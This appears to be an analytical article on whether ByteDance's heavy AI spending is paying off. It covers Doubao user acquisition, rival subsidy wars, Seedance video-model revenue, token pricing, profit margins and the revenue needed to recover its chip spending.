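ByteDance may also have promoted Doubao heavily during 2025, but nobody has published a figure, and the indirect evidence is thin. Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, expects his company's advertising revenue in late 2026 to look weak compared with late 2025, partly because of an AI marketing boom in late 2025, according to 钛媒体's *被红果改写的Q3财报季*. The timing fits the April sources, who said AI spending jumped in the second half of the year. But Wang was talking about AI companies in general, and some of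 the marketing may have been for Alibaba's Qwen, which was relaunched that November. AI companies also kept increasing their advertising on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, where they spent nearly twice as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

Doubao may not have needed much paid advertising. Michigan Public reports that Douyin users can message it inside the app as if it were another person, and Asia Society credits this link with boosting its numbers. When ByteDance advertises Doubao on Douyin, it gives up what another advertiser would have paid for the slot, so the cost appears as lower revenue rather than as a marketing expense. Revenue from China still grew by about 20% in 2025.

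The later campaigns give a rough upper limit on what ByteDance could have spent on promotion. Doubao had 157 million monthly users in late 2025. Acquiring all of them that year at Alibaba's 50 yuan each would have cost about 8 billion yuan, or $1.1 billion. At Tencent's price of roughly 230 yuan each, it would have cost about $5 billion. Both figures are far below the $24 billion by which reporters thought profit had fallen, and both overstate the cost, since many of those users had joined in 2023 and 2024.

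Serving users may have cost more than attracting them. ByteDance's models processed about 30 trillion tokens a day in September 2025. At 2.6 yuan per million tokens, that comes to 78 million yuan a day, or $4 billion over a full year. However, the daily volume in March was less than half that, and paying companies accounted for some of the usage. Much of the cost is also depreciation, rent and electricity already included in the AI budget.

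### Alibaba's profits and the other subsidy war

Alibaba spent more on the holiday than anyone else, so if the contest for users is ruinous, the damage should show in its profits. But that damage is hard to separate from the effects of Alibaba's price war over food delivery and "instant retail" (the delivery of shop goods within about an hour), which peaked in the second half of 2025.

In July to September 2026, an adjusted measure of Alibaba's profit rose by 260% from a year earlier, according to 杭州网's *互联网大厂最新财报里的新变化* (2026), which credits improvements in instant retail and cloud computing. Revenue grew by only 10%, to 271.5 billion yuan, so profit in the same quarter of 2025 must have been very low.

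Its competitors' results suggest that food delivery was the main reason. Meituan, China's largest delivery company, lost 14.1 billion yuan in its core local business in the third quarter of 2025 and made 5.7 billion a year later, according to 第一财经's *美团：第三季度收入1156亿元，同比增长21.6%* (2026). That improvement of almost 20 billion yuan is four times the total cost of Alibaba's AI coupons. JD.com, which also runs a delivery service, went from an operating loss of 1.1 billion yuan to a profit of 5.2 billion. Tencent had no comparable recovery, and its operating profit fell in the same quarter because of its new AI products.

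If AI had been the main burden on Alibaba's profit, that profit should have kept falling in 2026, because its AI spending kept rising. Capital spending rose 75% to 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to 杜 and 罗. But most of that spending has yet to reduce profit. If the equipment lasts five years, one such quarter's purchases add about 3.4 billion yuan to costs in each quarter of that period, and Alibaba keeps buying on this scale. Some of the equipment already earns money, though, and revenue from Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services grew by 53%.

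The contest for AI users also overlaps with the one in delivery. More than half of the 200 million orders placed through Qwen during the holiday were for drinks, so the coupons attracted customers to Alibaba's delivery service as well as to its chatbot. An accountant could reasonably charge the coupons to either business. To separate the spending on the two, Alibaba would have to publish Qwen's costs for January to March 2026, including the coupons.

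There is little sign so far that the contest for AI users has seriously hurt Alibaba's profits. But the food-delivery war showed that these companies were willing to lose tens of billions of yuan over takeaway meals, and most of them think AI is more important.

### What an early lead is worth

Defenders of the giveaways have a good precedent. In 2015 Tencent used digital red envelopes on WeChat to get people to try WeChat Pay, which then gained ground on Alibaba's dominant Alipay, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Plans $431M Lunar New Year AI Push Amid Chatbot Battle*. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, told Michigan Public that the rivalry between the payment companies also sped up the growth of Chinese e-commerce, and that "history is repeating".

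But payment apps have an advantage that chatbots lack. WeChat Pay becomes more useful as your friends and local shops join it, so people keep using it after the cash giveaways end. Doubao answers your question equally well whether or not your friends use it. A payment also takes almost no computing power, unlike a chatbot's answer.

One argument for seeking more users is that a company can train better models on their questions and corrections. This probably helps with everyday conversation, but ByteDance still fell behind Moonshot in harder work. Even after a surge in July, Moonshot's Kimi had about 8% as many users as Doubao.

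Habit is a better argument for ByteDance. Li Hao got free tea from Alibaba but still preferred the app he already knew, so Alibaba's money was largely wasted on him. But habit protects Doubao only for tasks people already use it for. In QuestMobile's September ranking of AI agents for office work, Tencent's WorkBuddy came first with 32 million monthly users and ByteDance's Doubao Work came fifth. Doubao Work had been out for only a month and may catch up, but Doubao's 419 million users had not been enough to put it first.

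The Information wrote during the holiday that Chinese technology giants had not yet worked out how to get people to pay for AI. A large free audience gives ByteDance more people to sell subscriptions to later, but those people have learned to expect AI for free, and ByteDance's competitors still offer it free.

The strongest reason to keep spending may be defensive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Alibaba sees the AI model as the starting point for everything else people do online. If shoppers begin by asking Qwen for a lipstick, Alibaba decides which shops they see, and merchants have less reason to buy advertisements on Douyin. Losing that advertising would cost ByteDance far more than a few billion yuan in prizes. On this view, Doubao can be worth its cost even if it never makes a profit, but that makes it very hard for ByteDance to tell when it is spending too much.

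Switching may become harder as assistants store people's files, settings and past work, which would make an early lead more valuable. But Alibaba's office agent can already import a user's history from WorkBuddy, 李 writes, and Doubao Work can import conversations and saved memories from other AI tools.

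## Whether the spending is paying off

The Information reported that ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, although revenue kept growing, rising around 30% to about $120 billion. No later results seem to have leaked, and 钛媒体 was still using these figures in mid-November.

The growth was exceptional by Chinese standards. 虎嗅网 puts growth at Tencent, Alibaba, Pinduoduo and Meituan at around 10% in the same period. But ByteDance kept only 16.7% of its revenue as profit, according to Lv, down from an inferred 22% to 24% a year earlier.

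| $ billion | First half of 2025 (inferred) | First half of 2026 | First half of 2026 at the year-earlier margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 92 | 120 | 120 |
| Costs and tax | 70 to 72 | 100 | 91 to 94 |
| Net profit | 20 to 22 | 20 | 26 to 29 |

So ByteDance earned roughly $6 billion to $9 billion less than it would have at the old margin. Its costs rose by about 40%.

### How much of the shortfall is AI

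The Information attributes the fall to AI spending, but ByteDance hasn't disclosed how much of the fall was due to AI and did not comment on the figures.

Depreciation explains a modest part. If ByteDance's equipment lasts five years and the company spent $15 billion on more equipment in the first half, the rate set by its May plan, depreciation on equipment bought since the start of 2024 would have been about $4 billion, up from $1.6 billion a year earlier. If it had grown in line with revenue, it would have been $2.1 billion, about $2 billion less.

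Tencent's accounts suggest a larger total. Its new AI products cost it 2.4% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 7.3% a year later. The same increase as a share of ByteDance's revenue would have cost about $6 billion in half a year, or $5 billion after tax at 15%, which is well over half of the shortfall. Tencent's figures cover a slightly later period, and ByteDance's costs could be higher or lower, but AI is a believable main cause of this shortfall, though not of the $24 billion fall in 2025.

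There are other candidates:

- **Slower growth in China.** 虎嗅网 estimates that growth in local services dropped from 50% to about 30%, and writes that ByteDance cut its full-year targets for both local services and e-commerce. Douyin was also offering bigger discounts.
- **More revenue from abroad.** TikTok's company for Britain, Europe and Latin America earned about 5% of revenue before interest and tax in 2025. If all overseas business earned that little and the Chinese business earned 29%, a rise of four percentage points in the overseas share would lower the group's margin by about one point, or $1.2 billion.
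- **The American joint venture**, which may now take part of TikTok's US profit.
- **Staff options**, if this measure of profit deducts them.

### Model sales reach a $4 billion rate

ByteDance's income from AI was small in 2025 but is now growing quickly. ByteDance's Volcano Engine earned only about 1.5 billion yuan ($0.2 billion) from selling access to models that year, according to 王 in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*. At the end of 2025, it expected to earn 10 billion yuan from these sales in 2026, and by April it had raised that target to 15 billion ($2.1 billion).

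*ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that an internal memo in July put the company's AI revenue at about $4 billion a year, the most any Chinese company had claimed. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) specifies that this is an annualised rate for the large-model business. Such a rate scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so ByteDance had not actually earned $4 billion.

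Even at that rate, AI would bring in $2 billion in six months. ByteDance's total revenue grew by about $28 billion, so nearly all of the growth came from its older businesses.

#### Seedance, the model that customers pay for

Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, told 张 and 邓 (2026), in *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*, that more than half of the company's model revenue in 2026 comes from Seedance, ByteDance's family of video-generation models. Seedance 2.0 came out in February. Demand over the Lunar New Year was so high that some users waited hours for a clip of ten-odd seconds, and ByteDance shifted computing power from free users to companies with contracts.

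Makers of short dramas, which people watch in brief episodes on their phones, are among the biggest customers. 王 writes that filming one the traditional way costs hundreds of thousands of yuan or even more than a million. In March, DoNews gave Seedance's price as about 1 yuan per second of video. A hundred minutes of footage would cost about 6,000 yuan, or 36,000 if the producer threw away five clips for every one kept. Actors, writers and editing cost extra, but the saving is large enough to explain why producers pay.

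Seedance's revenue is disputed. 王 reported more than 1 billion yuan a month. Tan replied that all the circulating figures were wrong and too high, according to 光锥智能's *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金* (2026). His denial is hard to reconcile with the July memo, because an annual rate of $4 billion is about 2.3 billion yuan a month, and more than half of that is over 1.1 billion. Sales may have jumped between June and July, or the $4 billion may include products that Tan doesn't count as model services.

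Seedance is probably very profitable to run. 张 and 邓 report estimates of 70% and 90% for its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Tan said the margin was lower than people thought. With revenue of 1 billion yuan a month and a margin of 70%, Seedance would make a gross profit of 8.4 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a year. ByteDance has to pay for training the next version out of that profit, and it released Seedance 2.5 within months.

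Some of the demand also depends on ByteDance's own support. 张 and 邓 describe a cycle in which Douyin and Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, increase their support for AI dramas, producers buy more from Volcano Engine, and the extra dramas bring the two apps more advertising. If the support is cash, the group is partly paying for its own sales. Suppose it gives a producer 100 yuan and the producer spends 60 yuan on Seedance. Volcano Engine records 60 yuan in revenue, but the group is at least 40 yuan worse off until the advertising revenue comes in.

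Seedance is still the best evidence for ByteDance's strategy of using more computation to make its models more intelligent. Zeng Yan, the young researcher who led it, wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer because training resources were tight. Management backed the larger model, and a source told Zhang and Deng that it worked because of its size and rich training data. But this is only one success, and people gave this account after the model had succeeded.

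### Most tokens earn very little

ByteDance prefers to publicise its token volume. Daily use of the Doubao models rose 1,500-fold, from 120 billion tokens in May 2024 to 180 trillion in June 2026, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026). That is real growth in use, but the reported revenue figures imply very different earnings per token.

| | Tokens | Revenue | Yuan per million tokens |
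|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Volcano Engine's sales of model access, 2025 | 962 trillion | 1.5 billion yuan | 1.6 |
| All use of Doubao models, mid-2026 | 180 trillion a day | 28 billion yuan a year | 0.4 |
| Seedance, if it earns 1 billion yuan a month | 0.7 trillion a day | 12 billion yuan a year | 46 |

The first row combines 王's revenue figure with the token share in 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), which reports that Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that models on China's public clouds processed in 2025. The last row uses the list price that DoNews reported in March, so the token count would be higher if customers received discounts. Even then, Seedance would account for less than 1% of the tokens but a large part of the revenue.

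The average is low mainly because ByteDance uses most of the tokens itself. The 962 trillion tokens on its public cloud come to 2.6 trillion a day, while the total for all uses was already 12.7 trillion a day in March 2025. The rest presumably went to Doubao, Douyin and other ByteDance products, whose use of Volcano Engine doesn't count as group revenue. Processing more of those tokens raises ByteDance's costs without raising its revenue, unless the products earn more as a result.

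The number of outside companies using over 1 trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine has also doubled since the end of 2025, to more than 200. But at the basic model's late-2025 price of 2.6 yuan per million tokens, a trillion tokens costs 2.6 million yuan, or less than $400,000. A manager at Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, told 光锥智能 that selling base models alone makes no money and can lose it.

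Alibaba, which leads in cloud computing, prefers to advertise its share of revenue. The carmaking industry shows why the choice matters. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba had 45.1% of the 8.3 billion yuan market for carmakers' public cloud infrastructure, while Volcano Engine had 45% of the 0.7 billion yuan market for AI systems in car cockpits, according to 钛媒体.

### Doubao earns less than a million yuan a day

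The Doubao app had more than 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 but earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to a LatePost report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is less than half a fen, or under a tenth of a US cent, per daily user.

It comes to at most 365 million yuan a year, about 7% of the 5 billion yuan that serving Doubao's users might cost under the lowest-cost assumption.

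ByteDance is now trying to charge professionals. 董 writes that in June the company launched Doubao Work, an office assistant with paid subscriptions. Coverage of QuestMobile's September rankings treated the product as about a month old, which implies an August launch. Both dates could be right if ByteDance opened it to different groups in stages. An enterprise version was still in internal testing on 30 July, according to DoNews.

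Subscriptions came too late to affect the first-half results much. To add $1 billion a year, ByteDance would need about 12 million people paying 50 yuan a month. That is only 3% of Doubao's monthly users, but most of them have free alternatives. Companies are probably more promising customers, and ByteDance seems to agree. 光锥智能 relays a report that ByteDance executives visited the American AI company Anthropic in the spring and that ByteDance soon afterwards moved resources from consumer products to business ones.

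### AI may earn more through advertising

Better AI could also raise revenue from Douyin and TikTok by choosing advertisements more accurately or making them more cheaply. A 4% increase would add $4 billion for every $100 billion of advertising revenue, as much as the annual rate of model sales. Most of that would be profit because ByteDance already has the audience.

But there is little sign of such a gain in the published figures. Total revenue growth barely changed, from 29% in 2025 to about 30%, and 虎嗅网 estimates that growth in China fell below 20%. TikTok did grow quickly. The value of goods sold on TikTok Shop rose by 92% in the first half, to $50.3 billion, according to 钛媒体, but new markets and the end of the threatened US ban are simpler explanations. (钛媒体 also has TikTok's US advertising growing by 27.9% in 2026, but the amounts it gives, $11.8 billion and $13.4 billion, imply 14%.)

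Weak consumer spending could be hiding an improvement in China. ByteDance could check this with a controlled test, but it hasn't published results from one.

### Where ByteDance's models stand

When ByteDance released Doubao 2.1 Pro in June, it said the model was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 证券时报 reports. ByteDance charged 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, and said the overall cost was nearly 80% lower than that of Anthropic's leading models.

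Three months later, The Information reported that ByteDance had fallen behind Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Both accounts could be true, since a launch event shows a model's best results and the rivals released several new models over the summer. 张 and 邓 also describe the June release as ByteDance's first big advance in programming, where it had long trailed the Chinese start-ups.

ByteDance's own researchers were still modest in December. In the talk that 王 reported on the 5th, Zhu Wenjia blamed ByteDance's gap with the leading laboratories partly on timing. Zhu said those laboratories had already bet in the second half of 2024 on giving models more computation while they answer, and AI had progressed faster in programming than ByteDance expected. ByteDance's internal models had improved quickly in 2026 at predicting text, the basic task of pre-training, but the leading laboratories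 had advanced quickly as well. Zhu also said ByteDance's next base model would be larger.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are much smaller than ByteDance. If they can build better language models, ByteDance's main shortage is not money, which seriously weakens the case for spending. One defence is that ByteDance refuses to train on American models' answers, while some rivals may do so. 虎嗅网 notes that ByteDance and Tencent were the only major Chinese companies that Anthropic did not accuse of this. But the accusations don't show how much the rivals gained, and customers choose a model for how well it works.

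ByteDance is among the world leaders in video generation. Seedance 2.5 can generate clips of up to 30 seconds, and by the autumn some film companies were trying a 4K version. This position gives ByteDance some pricing power, which it lacks in language models.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would match the leading laboratories in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, 钛媒体 reports. By then most of the chips it bought in 2025 will be near the end of a five-year life. If large returns depend on matching those laboratories, ByteDance will have to recover the cost of these chips mostly through what its researchers learn from using them.

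### Why Meta is worth more

Investors value ByteDance at much less than Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. 董 writes that CapLight, which tracks trades in private companies' shares, estimated ByteDance's value at $630 billion in September 2026, when Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion. Meta's first-half revenue was $117 billion, slightly less than ByteDance's, and grew at the same rate.

Meta is also spending enormous amounts on AI, so ByteDance's AI spending alone can't explain why investors prefer Meta.

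Profitability probably explains more of the valuation gap between Meta and ByteDance. Meta has kept roughly a third of its revenue as profit in recent years, about twice ByteDance's latest margin. If it still does, Meta is worth around 22 times its annual profit and ByteDance around 16 times. Meta's multiple is then about 1.4 times ByteDance's, compared with 2.8 times when measured against revenue. ByteDance's margin is thinner partly because of AI, but also because it sells through e-commerce and local services, which usually have lower margins than advertising.

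Other differences could account for the rest. Meta's shareholders can read audited accounts and sell on any trading day, whereas ByteDance's shareholders have to find a private buyer or wait for a buyback. ByteDance's shareholders also face the risk of new measures from both Washington and Beijing.

The $630 billion figure is uncertain. The Information reported that ByteDance offered in November to buy shares at a valuation of about $400 billion. 钛媒体 interprets the price as restraint, intended to keep shareholders' expectations realistic while AI reduces the margin. A simpler explanation is that ByteDance, as the buyer, benefited from a low price.

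Outside estimates of ByteDance's value have risen about 30% since an auction in November 2025 valued it at $480 billion, even as its margin fell. Investors clearly don't think AI is ruining the company. But the increase doesn't show that they approve of the AI budget, because the January 2026 deal over TikTok's US business also removed a major threat.

### What it would take to recover the cost

So far the direct returns are much smaller than the spending. ByteDance's capital spending in 2024 and 2025 and its May plan for 2026 add up to about $62 billion. With a five-year life, that equipment will cost $12.4 billion a year in depreciation once it is all running. AI revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and marketing:

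**revenue needed per year = yearly depreciation ÷ (1 − other costs per dollar of revenue)**

Some of the machines run recommendations and advertising for Douyin and TikTok, so the second column assigns only half of the depreciation to AI products.

| Other costs per dollar of AI revenue | All equipment, $ billion | Half of the equipment, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 cents | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| 50 cents | 24.8 | 12.4 |
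| 70 cents | 41.3 | 20.7 |

The July rate of $4 billion is less than half the lowest figure in the table. Sales have grown so fast that ByteDance could plausibly reach $9 billion in 2027, but $41 billion would take a tenfold increase. If the company raises its budget to $70 billion a year, every figure in the table rises.

A few numbers from inside the company would show whether it is getting closer:

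- **Gross profit from model sales**, with video and language separate and the cost of training shown beside it. Rising revenue from language models means little if ByteDance sells them at a loss.
- **Doubao's revenue and computing cost per user**, along with the share of subscribers who renew after a few months.
- **The gain in advertising revenue from new AI models**, measured in controlled tests.
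- **Operating profit with and without AI products**, which Tencent already publishes. If the difference shrinks as a share of revenue while ByteDance keeps investing, the spending is starting to pay for itself.
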